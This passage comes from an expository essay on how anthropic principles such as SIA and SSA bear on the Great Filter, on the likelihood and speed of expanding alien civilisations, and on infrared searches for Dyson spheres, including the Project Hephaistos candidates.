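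If they use SSA with a reference class of observers at our stage, nothing changes. Both worlds contain such observers, and all of them live on untouched planets. If they use SIA, World L gains a factor of 1,000, because it has 1,000 times as many observers like us. Our transition chance is then

(1 × 100% + 1,000 × 0.1%) / 1,001 ≈ 0.2%

In *SIA doomsday*, Katja Grace (2010) uses the self-indication assumption (SIA) to argue that much of the filter is probably still ahead of us, because more civilisations reach our stage if the filter is late than if it is early.

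### What the silence contributes

Worlds E and L have the same number of expanders, so they leave the same number of places untouched. We therefore can't use the silence to tell them apart, and the factor of 1,000 comes entirely from counting observers. To see what the silence adds, we need a third possibility, World M, where 1,000 planets in a million reach our stage and all of those civilisations expand.

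Suppose the expected number of fronts to have reached any given place by now is 0.1 in worlds E and L, so about 10% of places have been reached. World M has 1,000 times as many expanders, so the expected number is 100, and only about one place in 10^43 has not been reached. If the three worlds were equally likely at first, our transition chance was about 67%.

If we ignored the silence, SIA would favour L and M equally, since civilisations are equally common in both, and would put our transition chance at about 50%. But World M has almost no observers on untouched planets today. Once we take this into account, SIA rules M out and the chance falls to 0.2%. So under SIA, our not having been reached is very strong evidence. Grace's conclusion depends both on our existence, which suggests that civilisations are common, and on the silence, which then implies that they rarely expand.

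Under SSA, the result depends on which dates the reference class covers. If it contains only observers at our stage who are alive today, all three worlds remain equally likely. Kipping makes this point about a universe that is at least 99.9% full, provided some observers remain. World M would need more than 10^46 planets to be likely to contain even one civilisation at our stage today, but space may well be that large, or infinite.

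If the reference class includes observers at our stage from every date, World M again becomes unlikely, because nearly all of its civilisations would have arisen before the universe filled up, and hardly any as late as ours. Worlds E and L remain equally likely, because their expanders fill space at the same pace. Our chance of a transition then falls from 67% to 50%.

### Counting the expanders' descendants

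Both versions of SSA leave out the people or machines that live inside expanding civilisations. Suppose each civilisation at our stage has had 10^11 members, roughly the number of humans who have ever lived, and each expander eventually has 10^30. If the reference class includes everyone, one observer in 10^19 is at our stage in World E, and one in 10^16 in World L. That share is 1,000 times as large in World L, so SSA now favours World L by 1,000 to 1, as SIA does.

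According to *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, applying SSA to the Great Filter gives something close to the Doomsday Argument, which holds that a short future is more likely than it seems because we would be improbably early if humanity were going to have an enormous future population. SIA normally cancels the Doomsday Argument, since the extra weight it gives to a larger population exactly offsets the improbability of being early. It doesn't cancel Grace's version, because the number of observers in exactly our position still counts after the cancellation, and a late filter makes that number larger.

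Grace later developed the argument in a thesis. Its main point, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's short profile *Katja Grace*, is that SIA, SSA and Full Non-indexical Conditioning basically agree that the future part of the filter is larger than we would otherwise think. Full Non-indexical Conditioning means conditioning on everything you know, including your exact memories, and it usually gives the same answers as SIA. SSA agrees if the reference class is wide enough to include expanders, but with the narrow class it gives no reason to prefer World L.

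### How full a universe SIA favours

Kipping's calculation assumes that the number of civilisations like ours rises in proportion to the number of expanders. In his notation, λ is the rate at which expanders arise and kλ is the expected number of fronts that have reached a given place. The number of observers on untouched planets is then proportional to

λ × e^(−kλ)

The first factor increases with how often civilisations arise, and the second decreases as expanders fill more of the universe. Their product is largest at kλ = 1, when 63% of the universe is full.

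That doesn't make 63% the most probable answer, because the probabilities also depend on what we believed about λ beforehand. Olson starts by treating every order of magnitude of λ as equally likely, since we have so little idea how often expanders arise. SIA then gives X, the expected number of arrivals, a probability density of e^(−X). The share of the universe that is full is 1 − e^(−X), so every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

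The result still narrows the uncertainty in X from many orders of magnitude to about two. X has a 90% probability of lying between 0.05 and 3. For fronts moving at a tenth of light speed with Kipping's early start, that range runs from one expander per 14 million galaxies to one per 230,000.

Kipping also considers counting observers at all dates instead of only today's. If expanders arise more often, the universe fills sooner, but in his rough calculation it still produces more observers in total, so this count would favour universes that fill early. But we know that we live 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and counting only observers who could live at this date gives the formula above again.

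### Olson and Ord on survival and speed

Kipping's formula holds the transition chance fixed. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, let it vary, along with the speed of expansion. They write γ for the rate at which civilisations reach our stage, q for the transition chance and v for the speed as a fraction of light speed. The calculation then has three steps:

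1. The number of observers like us, on untouched planets today, is proportional to γ × e^(−γqv³s). Here s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe, and γqv³s is the expected number of arrivals.
2. As in Olson's calculation, each order of magnitude of the unknown rate gets equal probability. Mathematically, this means multiplying by 1/γ, which leaves e^(−γqv³s).
3. Adding up over all values of γ gives 1/(qv³s).

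SIA therefore divides our prior probability for each value of q by q, and our prior probability for each speed by v³. Halving q, the transition chance, lets twice as many civilisations like ours arise before the universe fills, which doubles the weight. If we start with even odds in each case, SIA makes a transition chance of 0.1% a hundred times as likely as one of 10%, and a speed of 0.1c 729 times as likely as one of 0.9c.

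The constant s is the same for every q and v, so it drops out. This answers one of the first objections to Grace's argument. *SIA won't doom you* pointed out that arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old the Galaxy is. Olson and Ord include our date, and their result is the same whatever the date is.

They regard the effect on speed as a test of SIA. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to develop very light interstellar spacecraft, aims for 0.2c. If engineers later showed that expansion at 0.9c was practical, that would count heavily against SIA, unless astronomers had already searched for expanders and found none.

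A search matters because it adds a second penalty. Slow expanders are visible for a long time before they arrive, so if we see none, we lose most of the reason to expect slow expansion. Suppose that a survey would detect a share F of the expanders whose light has reached us but whose fronts have not. If it finds nothing, the weight becomes

1 / (q × (v³ + F(1 − v³)))

When F is 50%, the preference for 0.1c over 0.9c falls from 729:1 to less than 2:1, and with a complete survey it disappears.

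But the factor of 1/q remains however thorough the survey is, because finding no expanding civilisations limits only the product of γ and q. Even finding one would leave this factor unchanged in the model, because a single expander could come from a few civilisations that usually expand or from many that rarely do. A null search therefore gives no reason to be more or less optimistic about human survival than SIA already implied.

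Our own progress would be better evidence. Olson and Ord note that if humanity developed the technology for cosmic expansion, the estimate of q would move back towards its original value. In World L, 999 of every 1,000 civilisations at our stage fail before they expand. If we reached the point where we were almost certain to launch, we would belong to a group that is equally common in both worlds, and SIA would again give even odds.

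### How small can the transition chance get?

The 1/q rule stops applying at some point, because the universe could produce only so many civilisations. Suppose each galaxy might have produced anywhere from almost no civilisations to a million, and someone is 99% sure that the transition chance is 10% and gives a 1% probability to its being practically zero. In Kipping's model, at a tenth of light speed with an early start, SIA turns that 1% into odds of about 700 million to one in favour of the chance being practically zero.

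Many people reject SIA because of conclusions like this. The standard objection is that it would make a "presumptuous philosopher" confident about which of two physical theories is true before anyone has done the experiment, just because one of them implies more observers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rejected SIA for much the same reason. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* accepts this kind of reasoning and applies it to life travelling between stars. If such travel is possible, there could be a billion times as many civilisations, so we probably live in a universe where it happens. SSA also has a comparable weakness, since its answers depend on a reference class that nobody knows how to choose.

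The calculation also casts doubt on a claim that SIA is evidence for expanders. Kipping argues that if no civilisation ever expanded, SIA would lead us to expect a crowded universe, which seems to conflict with the silence. He concludes that something must limit the number of observers and that expanders would do so, though he adds that they are not the only possible explanation. The conflict is weak, because it is hard to rule out by observation a universe crowded with civilisations that stay at home. SIA favours expanders only if we have already excluded very small transition chances.

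### Surrounded or alone

The two most detailed calculations both exclude very low transition chances. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, gives no weight to chances below one in 10,000, and Cook gives none to chances below one in 100.

Finnveden estimates that an expander travelling at 80% of light speed could have reached us by now from any of 1.74 × 10^16 Earth-like planets. If a fraction f of such planets produce expanders, the chance that none has arrived is (1 − f)^(1.74 × 10^16). Our not having been reached is therefore strong evidence against any f much above 10^-16, while the self-indication assumption (SIA) counts against low values. Finnveden deliberately starts from a pessimistic prior, in which life typically appears on one planet in 10^100. Even so, the two effects bring the median of f to 3.9 × 10^-17, or one expander for every 26 quadrillion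 such planets.

Multiplying this by the number of planets gives 0.68 expected arrivals, and Olson's formula gives a median of 0.69. The two calculations share most of their assumptions, but they use very different priors for the origin of life, and this difference barely changes the result.

Finnveden then simulated who would take which galaxies if humanity began expanding now. On average, other civilisations had already taken 95% of the galaxies that probes from Earth could reach. Of the 5% where we would arrive first, others would eventually have taken about two-thirds. That share ranged from roughly 50% to 80% under different assumptions about speed, planet formation and the time civilisations need to evolve.

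Cook compared SIA with two versions of SSA, using three priors for how common civilisations are. The table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe, given that no expanders are visible.

| Rule | Civilisations fairly common beforehand | Middle prior | Civilisations rare beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, observers outside expanding civilisations | 64% | 85% | 92% |
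| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The choice between SIA and SSA changes the answer far more than the choice of prior does. The SSA figures would be lower, though, if we were certain that planets around long-lived stars can support observers.

Under SIA, Cook found the same 1/q effect on the transition chance that Olson and Ord found. This has the odd implication that other civilisations will almost certainly fill the galaxies around us, but ours will probably not expand.

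### Acting without choosing a probability

Finnveden thinks it is better to ask how we should act. Stuart Armstrong's Anthropic Decision Theory treats a decision as made on behalf of everyone who reasons in exactly the same way, so a choice matters more in worlds that contain more such people. The theory doesn't raise the probability of worlds with more observers like us.

In World E, one civilisation per million planets faces our choices, and it is certain to expand. In World L, 1,000 per million planets face them, and each has a 0.1% chance of expanding. The larger number of civilisations exactly offsets the smaller chance, so the total effect on the long-term future is the same in both worlds. Someone who cares about that total should act as if the odds between the two worlds were still even, so Grace's argument should not change what they do.

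Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* similarly holds that the more plausible anthropic views count against an early filter, but that an early filter may still matter as much as the other possibilities because we could do more good if there were one. This reasoning doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether humanity will survive. It also requires accepting that our decisions are linked to those of people we will never meet, which many decision theorists deny.

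### Why we are not inside an expander

*The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta, 2023) uses SSA to argue against the grabby aliens model. In that model, grabby civilisations explain why we don't live much later, around a red dwarf. But these civilisations would presumably have enormous populations. Cook cites Bostrom's estimate that the resources of our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10^29 simulated human lives per second. Barta argues that if we should be surprised not to live around a red dwarf, we should be at least as surprised not to belong to a grabby civilisation.

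The natural reply is to restrict the reference class to civilisations that arose independently, as Hanson and colleagues do in effect. This excludes the descendants of an expander, because they did not evolve on their own planet. Barta objects that the class could just as freely be chosen differently. Widening it to everyone who lives on a planet includes the grabby observers again, while narrowing it to civilisations that arose around yellow stars also excludes those around red dwarfs, which leaves the model with nothing to explain.

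The restricted class is less arbitrary than Barta suggests, because the model is about when civilisations originate, and a colony founded by an expander isn't a new origin. This explains why the class suits the question, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that the earliness argument needs, which is that we should reason as if we had been picked at random from that class.

One could instead keep the wide reference class and deny that grabby territory contains many observers. Machines might expand without being conscious, or a whole civilisation might share a single mind. Barta finds these replies unappealing because even a tiny population density would produce a great many observers over such large volumes. One could also give up SSA, which Barta thinks would mean accepting our early date as a wild coincidence. But under SIA there is no reference class for us to be typical of, so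 his paradox doesn't arise.

In Cook's results, switching from the narrow to the wide class hardly changes the probability that we are alone, but it matters more for predictions about our own future. The wide class favours a small chance of transition and slow expansion, much as SIA does, because a small chance and slow expansion both reduce the number of observers who are unlike us.

Expanders might also create observers like us by simulating civilisations at our stage. If each expander runs a fixed number of these simulations, Worlds E and L contain equally many simulated observers, because they contain equally many expanders. If simulated observers far outnumber the others, SIA no longer favours L. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises this objection against Grace and against Olson and Ord. It replaces the prediction that we will probably fail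 with the suggestion that we are probably simulated.

### Conclusions that don't depend on the rule

With simulations set aside, the results for Worlds E, L and M are as follows.

| Rule | World E | World L | World M | Our transition chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| SSA, observers at our stage today | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| SSA, observers at our stage at any date | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
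| SSA, all observers at any date | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 0.2% |
| SIA | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 0.2% |

Under every rule, our not having been reached fails to distinguish an early filter from a late one if both allow the same number of expanders at the same dates. Preferring one to the other requires some other reason, such as biology, evidence about the risks we face, or a rule for counting observers. Under each rule, not having been reached either lowers our transition chance or leaves it unchanged.

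The upper limit on expanders is nearly as robust. World M, where civilisations are common and regularly expand, remains possible only if we compare ourselves just with observers alive today and the universe is large enough to contain some despite the expansion. Even then, the selection effect explains why no expansion front has reached us but not why we see none in the distance.

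## Whether an expansion could be seen before it arrived

Nobody like us would be here to notice if an expander had taken over Earth long ago, but we could see one that is still on its way, because its light travels ahead of it. The length of the warning depends on the expander's speed. Suppose one starts a billion light years away, in a universe that isn't expanding. At a tenth of light speed, its front takes 10 billion years to reach Earth and its light takes one billion, so anyone here has 9 billion years to see it coming. At 99% of light speed, the warning is only about 10 million years.

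### How many should be in view

The formula that counts arriving fronts can also count arriving light:

1. In Kipping's static universe, the expected number of fronts that have reached us is X = (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴, where u is the speed of the fronts.
2. Light spreads from each origin in the same way, but at speed c. Replacing u with c gives the expected number of expanders whose light has reached us, which is X × (c/u)³.
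3. These include the expanders whose fronts have arrived as well. Subtracting those leaves the ones we could see coming: X × ((c/u)³ − 1).

The middle columns of the table set X to 1 as an example, meaning that expanders have filled 63% of the universe. The last column shows how full the universe could be while still leaving a perfect search a 5% chance of finding nothing.

| Speed of fronts | Expected number in view | Chance of seeing none | Fullest universe with a 5% chance of an empty sky |
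|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 999 | about 1 in 10^434 | 0.3% |
| 0.5c | 7 | 0.09% | 35% |
| 0.8c | 0.95 | 39% | 96% |
| 0.9c | 0.37 | 69% | 99.97% |
| 0.99c | 0.03 | 97% | practically 100% |

For simplicity, this calculation ignores cosmic expansion, lets new expanders arise in territory that others already hold, and treats every expander as visible from the moment it starts. Ignoring cosmic expansion doesn't change the ratio, because expansion stretches the distances covered by light and by fronts in the same proportion. Olson derives the same ratio for an expanding universe with any history of origins. Letting expanders arise in occupied territory makes the expected number too high, but it doesn't affect the chance of seeing none. Wherever the formula counts an expander that could not have arisen, we would see the territory of an earlier one instead.

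The assumption that an expansion would be visible from the start is more doubtful. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) allows for a delay between the arrival of probes in a galaxy and the engineering that makes the galaxy look different. In the opening example, a delay of 10 million years would remove nearly all the warning of a front at 99% of light speed. With a long enough delay, the visible change can even spread faster than light, because the galaxies move apart while the probes wait. No signal travels faster than light, since probes already in place make each change locally. At 99% of light speed and today's rate of cosmic expansion, a delay of about 150 million years would be enough, and it would then be practically impossible to see the engineering from a distance before it reached us. That is far longer than the 10 million years Olson later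 allows for colonising a galaxy.

For slow expanders, then, an empty sky is ordinary evidence. The selection effect on our existence can explain why no front has reached us, but not why 999 expanders are missing from view. In the model, expanders start independently, and those still on their way started at different places and times from any that could have reached us, so learning that none has arrived doesn't change how many we should expect to see.

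In Kipping's model, expanders that start early and travel at a tenth of light speed would fill half the universe if there were one per million galaxies. A perfect search that found nothing would lower the limit on their number to about one per 230 million galaxies. If each galaxy has had one civilisation at our stage, the chance of such a civilisation making the transition could then be no more than about one in 230 million. For expanders travelling at 99% of light speed, finding nothing is almost no evidence, since we would probably see nothing even if they had filled nearly all of the universe.

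### Olson's models

Olson's 2014 paper uses mathematics from the physics of phase transitions, in which bubbles of a new state appear at random and grow until they fill all of space. The model depends on the rate at which expanders appear, which nobody knows to within many orders of magnitude. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, calculates this rate from an assumption about how late we are among civilisations at our stage. The more common expanders are, the sooner they fill the universe, and the later our own date looks.

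Olson worked through 81 scenarios, combining nine expansion speeds, three degrees of lateness and three histories of when life could arise. The table gives the expected number of visible expanders for the history in which gamma-ray bursts, which can sterilise planets, delayed the evolution of intelligence.

| Speed of fronts | We arrived at the average date | One standard deviation late | Two standard deviations late |
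|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 57 | 520 | 1,800 |
| 0.3c | 2.1 | 19 | 67 |
| 0.5c | 0.40 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 0.8c | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 0.9c | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

Dividing these numbers by (c/u)³ − 1 gives nearly constant expected arrivals within each column, about 0.06, 0.5 and 1.8 respectively. How late we are determines how full the universe is (about 6%, 41% or 84%), and the expansion speed determines how much of that we can see. The history of life matters less. At half of light speed and the average date, the expected number is 0.24 with no gamma-ray bursts and 0.75 with unrealistically severe catastrophes.

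Any expanders we saw would probably be very far away. If they expand at half the speed of light and we are one standard deviation late, we would have to look about 2 billion light years out to expect to see even one. They would also look very large. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, calculates that at the origin rate which best fits our date, the nearest one would typically cover 2.7% of the sky if it expanded at 0.1c, and 0.22% at 0.5c. Even the smaller figure is more than 400 times the area of the full Moon. Very deep images of many small patches of sky could therefore be enough to find one, without examining every galaxy, because some patches would probably fall inside the altered region.

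Olson expects a trade-off between how many expanders are visible and how easy each is to recognise. Better technology should allow both faster travel and more thorough engineering of galaxies. Slow expanders would then be numerous and nearer, but their galaxies might look almost natural. There would probably be no fast expanders in view, although their changes to galaxies would be unmistakable.

Some civilisations might instead fill their own galaxy and then stop. Olson thinks this is unlikely to be the usual outcome, because a civilisation that has settled 100 billion stars has shown that it has the means and motive to continue. This argument is weaker for a civilisation whose probes can cross 5 light years but not 15 million. If civilisations that stop arise no more often than expanders, we should expect at most about eight of them within view when X is 1 and expanders move at half the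 speed of light.

Olson later asked how likely we are to see an expanding civilisation. He takes as a reasonable upper limit the origin rate at which we would expect one to have reached us by now, since that rate would put us among the last 7% to 10% of civilisations to reach our stage. The expected number of visible expanders is proportional to the origin rate. For expansion faster than half the speed of light, that number is below ten even at the limit, so a sighting is likely only if the true rate is within a factor of ten of the limit. A prior spread evenly over a thousand orders of magnitude gives this a probability of about 0.1%, and one that gives less weight to extremely small rates puts it between 3% and 10%. Olson concludes that we should expect to see no altered galaxies, however carefully we look. Most hypotheses about fast expanders therefore predict an empty sky, so observing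 one does little to distinguish between them.

### From an empty sky to a high speed

Hanson and colleagues instead infer how fast grabby civilisations expand from the fact that we see none. They assume that these civilisations exist and hold a third to a half of the universe by the time a typical one arises. For each speed, they compare the number of simulated civilisations that see no others when they arise with the number that do. Below about a third of light speed, far fewer see none than see others. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half of light speed.

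The formula for visible expanders shows how firm this conclusion is. As before, the number of possible origins in their model grows as X^(n/(n+1)) for n hard steps, and a place is still free with a chance of e^(−X). The chance that no light has arrived there either is e^(−X(c/u)³). Averaging both over all possible origins and dividing gives

share of grabby civilisations that see no others = (u/c)^(3n/(n+1))

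With six hard steps, the share of civilisations that see no other when they arise is 0.3% if civilisations expand at a tenth of the speed of light, 6% at a third, 17% at half, 48% at three-quarters and 76% at nine-tenths. At half the speed of light, 83% therefore do see another, which agrees with the simulation's figure of at least three-quarters.

The evidence against 0.1c is therefore strong, but half of light speed is not a sharp boundary. If civilisations expand at 0.5c, the chance of an empty sky is one in six, so seeing one favours 0.9c over 0.5c by only about 4.5 to one. Someone who initially thought 0.5c ten times as likely as 0.9c, perhaps on engineering grounds, should still think it about twice as likely. An empty sky is also evidence against the existence of grabby civilisations, because it is certain if there are none.

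All this assumes that we would recognise an altered region. If the changes are too slight for us to have noticed yet, Hanson and colleagues predict that astronomers could still find long circular arcs where the edges of these territories cross the sky. In their simulation with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the largest territory in view usually spans about 8 to 52 degrees, compared with half a degree for the Moon. A territory 30 degrees across would have an edge about 93 degrees long.

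### Whether anything can travel that fast

Olson expects all advanced civilisations to expand at about the same speed, because the resources needed to go faster rise steeply and become infinite at some unknown speed below that of light. The row of the table that applies to us depends on that practical limit. He relies partly on *Eternity in Six Hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. He says it makes a strong case that travel between galaxies takes hardly more effort or resources than travel between stars, only more time. He also cites it for the claim that even fairly simple fission rockets could exceed 0.3c.

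He adds that engineers on Earth already regard probes at 0.2c as practical, referring to Breakthrough Starshot. But Starshot's tiny craft would fly past their target, while an expanding civilisation's probes have to stop and build a factory.

Stopping is probably harder than starting. A civilisation can launch a probe with equipment that stays at home, but the probe needs its own means of braking. For a rocket with exhaust speed w, the ratio of its weight before braking to its weight afterwards is

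e^((c/w) × artanh(u/c))

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Hart's fusion ship, which needed nine times its own weight in hydrogen to reach a tenth of light speed and stop again, implies an exhaust speed of about 0.087c. The table applies that figure to faster probes. It also gives the time the Sun takes to radiate enough energy to launch a one-tonne probe with its braking fuel, if nothing is lost along the way.

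| Speed | Fuel needed to stop one tonne | Solar output needed for the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 2 tonnes | 4 billionths of a second |
| 0.5c | 550 tonnes | 20 millionths of a second |
| 0.8c | 300,000 tonnes | 0.05 seconds |
| 0.9c | 22 million tonnes | 7 seconds |
| 0.99c | 15 trillion tonnes | 8 months |

Energy is therefore not the main obstacle for a civilisation that has surrounded its star with collectors. But at 0.8c, it would have to accelerate the mass of a loaded oil tanker for every tonne it delivered. A rocket that turned all its fuel into a beam of light would need far less, only 3.4 tonnes of fuel to stop one tonne from 0.9c and 13 tonnes from 0.99c. Olson's first model assumes a similar engine, powered by a microscopic black hole, along with magnetic scoops that collect fuel on the way. Known physics may allow such engines, but nobody has built one.

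Cosmic expansion also slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, but only slightly. Over a typical gap of 15 million light years, the probe loses about 0.1% of its momentum. A probe launched at 99% of light speed would still be moving at 96% of light speed even if it coasted until the universe had doubled in size.

Dust is another danger, and is partly why Loeb objects that such speeds would take unrealistic amounts of shielding. A grain weighing a millionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of about 100 grams of TNT at 0.1c, 3 kilograms at 0.5c and 130 kilograms at 0.99c. Sending spare probes helps only if such collisions are fairly rare. If probes hit an average of ten lethal grains per trip, about one in 22,000 gets through, so some of a large fleet would still arrive, but at an average of a hundred grains only about one in 10^43 survives.

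The front may advance more slowly than the probes travel. Crossing a 15-million-light-year gap at 0.9c takes nearly 17 million years. If the probes then paused for 10,000 years to build the next generation, the front would hardly slow down. But if they first spent 10 million years colonising the whole galaxy, the front would advance at only 0.56c.

If fusion is the best way to brake, the practical speed limit may be closer to 0.5c than to 0.9c. In that case, if expanders had filled much more than a third of the universe, a perfect search would almost certainly find one.

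## What searches have ruled out

Searches cover a limited number of stars and galaxies, and each can detect only some of the things a transition might produce. Waste heat is the hardest of these to hide.

### Why energy use shows up as heat

Nearly all the starlight a civilisation uses ends up as heat, which has to escape into space or its machines would overheat. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, describe a civilisation's energy use with four quantities. If it isn't storing energy, they must balance:

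starlight absorbed + energy from other sources = waste heat + energy sent away in other forms

The last term could include radio beams or neutrinos. If that term is small, a civilisation that absorbs half its star's light gives off at least half the star's output as infrared radiation.

How hot the collectors get depends on their distance from the star. Suppose a thin black shell of radius r absorbs all the light of a star with luminosity L and radiates from its outer surface. Its temperature T then settles where

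L = 4πr² × σT⁴

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates a surface's temperature to the power it radiates. For the Sun's luminosity and a radius of one astronomical unit (AU), Earth's distance from the Sun, T is 394 kelvin, or about 120 °C. Such a shell glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres, compared with 0.5 for sunlight. The temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of the radius, so a shell at 4 AU would be at 197 kelvin. A swarm of separate collectors has the same temperature as a full shell at the same distance, unless the collectors radiate from both sides, in which case it is about 330 kelvin at 1 AU.

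A civilisation could make its heat undetectable to current surveys by building further from its star, but it would gain little power. At 100 kelvin, a shell around the Sun would need a radius of about 15 AU and 240 times the area of one at 1 AU. The maximum efficiency of a heat engine running between the Sun's surface and the shell would rise only from about 93% to 98%. A civilisation interested mainly in computing would have a better reason to build a cold shell, since erasing each bit would take about a quarter as much energy as at 1 AU.

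### A hundred thousand galaxies

The largest search for galaxy-wide civilisations, Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology (G-HAT), used data from the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), a space telescope that mapped the whole sky in 2010 at four wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres. Griffith and colleagues began with about 203,000 sources that looked larger than a point, removed artefacts, crowded regions and ordinary stars, and inspected images of the remaining 76,000 by eye. Their final catalogue contains the 563 reddest sources.

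WISE could see about 100,000 galaxies as more than points of light. None of them turns more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation, and only 50 emit enough that the share could exceed 50%. Dust could explain those 50 without a civilisation, because it also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared. One of them is Arp 220, a well-known dusty galaxy that is forming stars rapidly. The survey is more sensitive to waste heat in elliptical galaxies, many of which have little dust. Griffith and colleagues estimate that waste heat equal to a few per cent of the starlight would be noticeable there.

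*How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) calls this a weak limit because 85% is close to the most a civilisation could capture. But it tightly limits how many galaxies could hold a civilisation that does capture that much. If three galaxies in 100,000 held one, a sample of this size would have only a 5% chance of containing none, so with 95% confidence at most about one galaxy in 33,000 holds one. If each galaxy has had one civilisation at our stage, the chance of such a civilisation going on to capture that much is at most about one in 33,000. If each has had 93 million, as Garrett's numbers for his AI filter imply, the chance is at most about one in 3 trillion.

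This calculation treats the galaxies as independent, which is reasonable for civilisations that fill their own galaxy and stop, but an expander would take neighbouring galaxies together. If G-HAT's sample is roughly approximated as all the galaxies in a sphere around us, the sphere would have a radius of about 430 million light years at the density Kipping uses. The oldest territories in his model, expanding at a tenth of light speed, would have more than twice that radius, so the whole sample could easily fit into a gap between territories.

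In Kipping's static model, if expanders moving at a tenth of light speed had filled half the universe, an average of about two territories that had not reached us would overlap the sphere, with a one-in-eight chance of none. For G-HAT to have had only a 5% chance of finding nothing, expanders would need to have filled about 63% of the universe, compared with 0.3% for a perfect search. Even the 63% figure assumes that they capture over 85% of the light in every galaxy they settle. If they moved at half of light speed, an average of only 0.14 territories would overlap the sphere in a half-filled universe, so finding none is almost no evidence that they haven't filled that much.

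Other galaxy-scale searches have looked for missing starlight instead of extra heat. James Annis published one in 1999 that covered about a thousandth as many galaxies as G-HAT. Faster-rotating spiral galaxies are usually brighter, so he looked for ones that were too dim for their rotation speed. This method works whatever the temperature of the waste heat, and even if a civilisation sends its energy away in an undetectable form. In *Project Hephaistos* (2024), Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues list several later searches for galaxy-wide engineering, the latest from 2021, and say that none produced a strong candidate.

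### Seven stars with too much infrared light

Single stars are harder to search than galaxies because there are so many and because dust looks so much like a Dyson sphere. Suazo and colleagues point out that their model of a partial Dyson sphere is mathematically identical to a standard model of a thin disc of dust. The only free parameters in both are the material's temperature and its covering factor, which is the share of starlight it intercepts. If the covering factor is 0.1, the star looks 10% dimmer and the material re-emits that 10% as infrared.

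Earlier surveys looked mainly for nearly complete Dyson spheres. The astronomers Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura found none around 545 stars within about 80 light years. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, looks for partial ones. In its first paper, from 2022, the project compared the infrared brightness of more than 100 million stars with what Dyson spheres would produce. In the most favourable case, the comparison showed that at most about one star in 100,000 could have one.

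The second search, by Suazo and colleagues, tried to pick out individual candidates:

1. They took about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years and kept the 320,000 that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres.
2. They compared each star with 220,745 models, which combined 265 real stars with shells at 100 to 700 kelvin and covering factors of at least 0.1. Around the Sun, shells at those temperatures would lie between about 0.3 and 15 AU.
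3. About 11,000 stars matched a model to within 0.2 magnitudes on average, or roughly 20% in brightness.
4. A neural network removed stars in glowing clouds of gas and dust. Further checks removed young or variable stars, weak detections and images in which sources overlapped.

Seven stars remained, all of them red dwarfs. In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three weaker candidates and examined all ten. The shells that best fit the data would have temperatures of 99 to 275 kelvin and intercept about 6 to 17% of the starlight. The stars looked like ordinary red dwarfs, and those with spectra showed no clear signs of youth. This made dust a difficult explanation, because the few red dwarfs known to have such bright dust discs do show signs of youth.

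The infrared light could also have come from something behind the stars. WISE blurs sources together if they are less than about 6 arcseconds apart at 12 micrometres, or 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to three of the seven stars. They suggested that these were distant galaxies hidden by hot dust, which are bright in the infrared but hardly visible otherwise. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) used networks of radio telescopes to study the source near one of the three, candidate G, and found that it was the bright core of a galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

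*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the infrared light of the other nine candidates was centred on the star, and looked for faint neighbours in deeper images. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) then reported James Webb Space Telescope observations of candidates D and E. A shell at the fitted temperature would be too close to either star for even this telescope to separate them. The images instead showed a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star and billions of light years further away, which accounts for the extra infrared.

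| Candidates | Evidence for a background source |
|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images and spectra show a distant galaxy beside each star |
| G | Radio images show an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away |
| B, C | The infrared light is centred about 3 to 4 arcseconds from the star, near another source |
| A | A radio source lies close by, which is suggestive |
| F, H, J | Marginal |
| I | No clear sign |

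Candidate I is therefore the only one without any sign of contamination, but this is weak evidence in its favour. The archival check had found no clear sign of contamination for candidate D either, and Webb then found a galaxy there. Candidate I's signal is also faint, only 2.4 times the noise at 12 micrometres.

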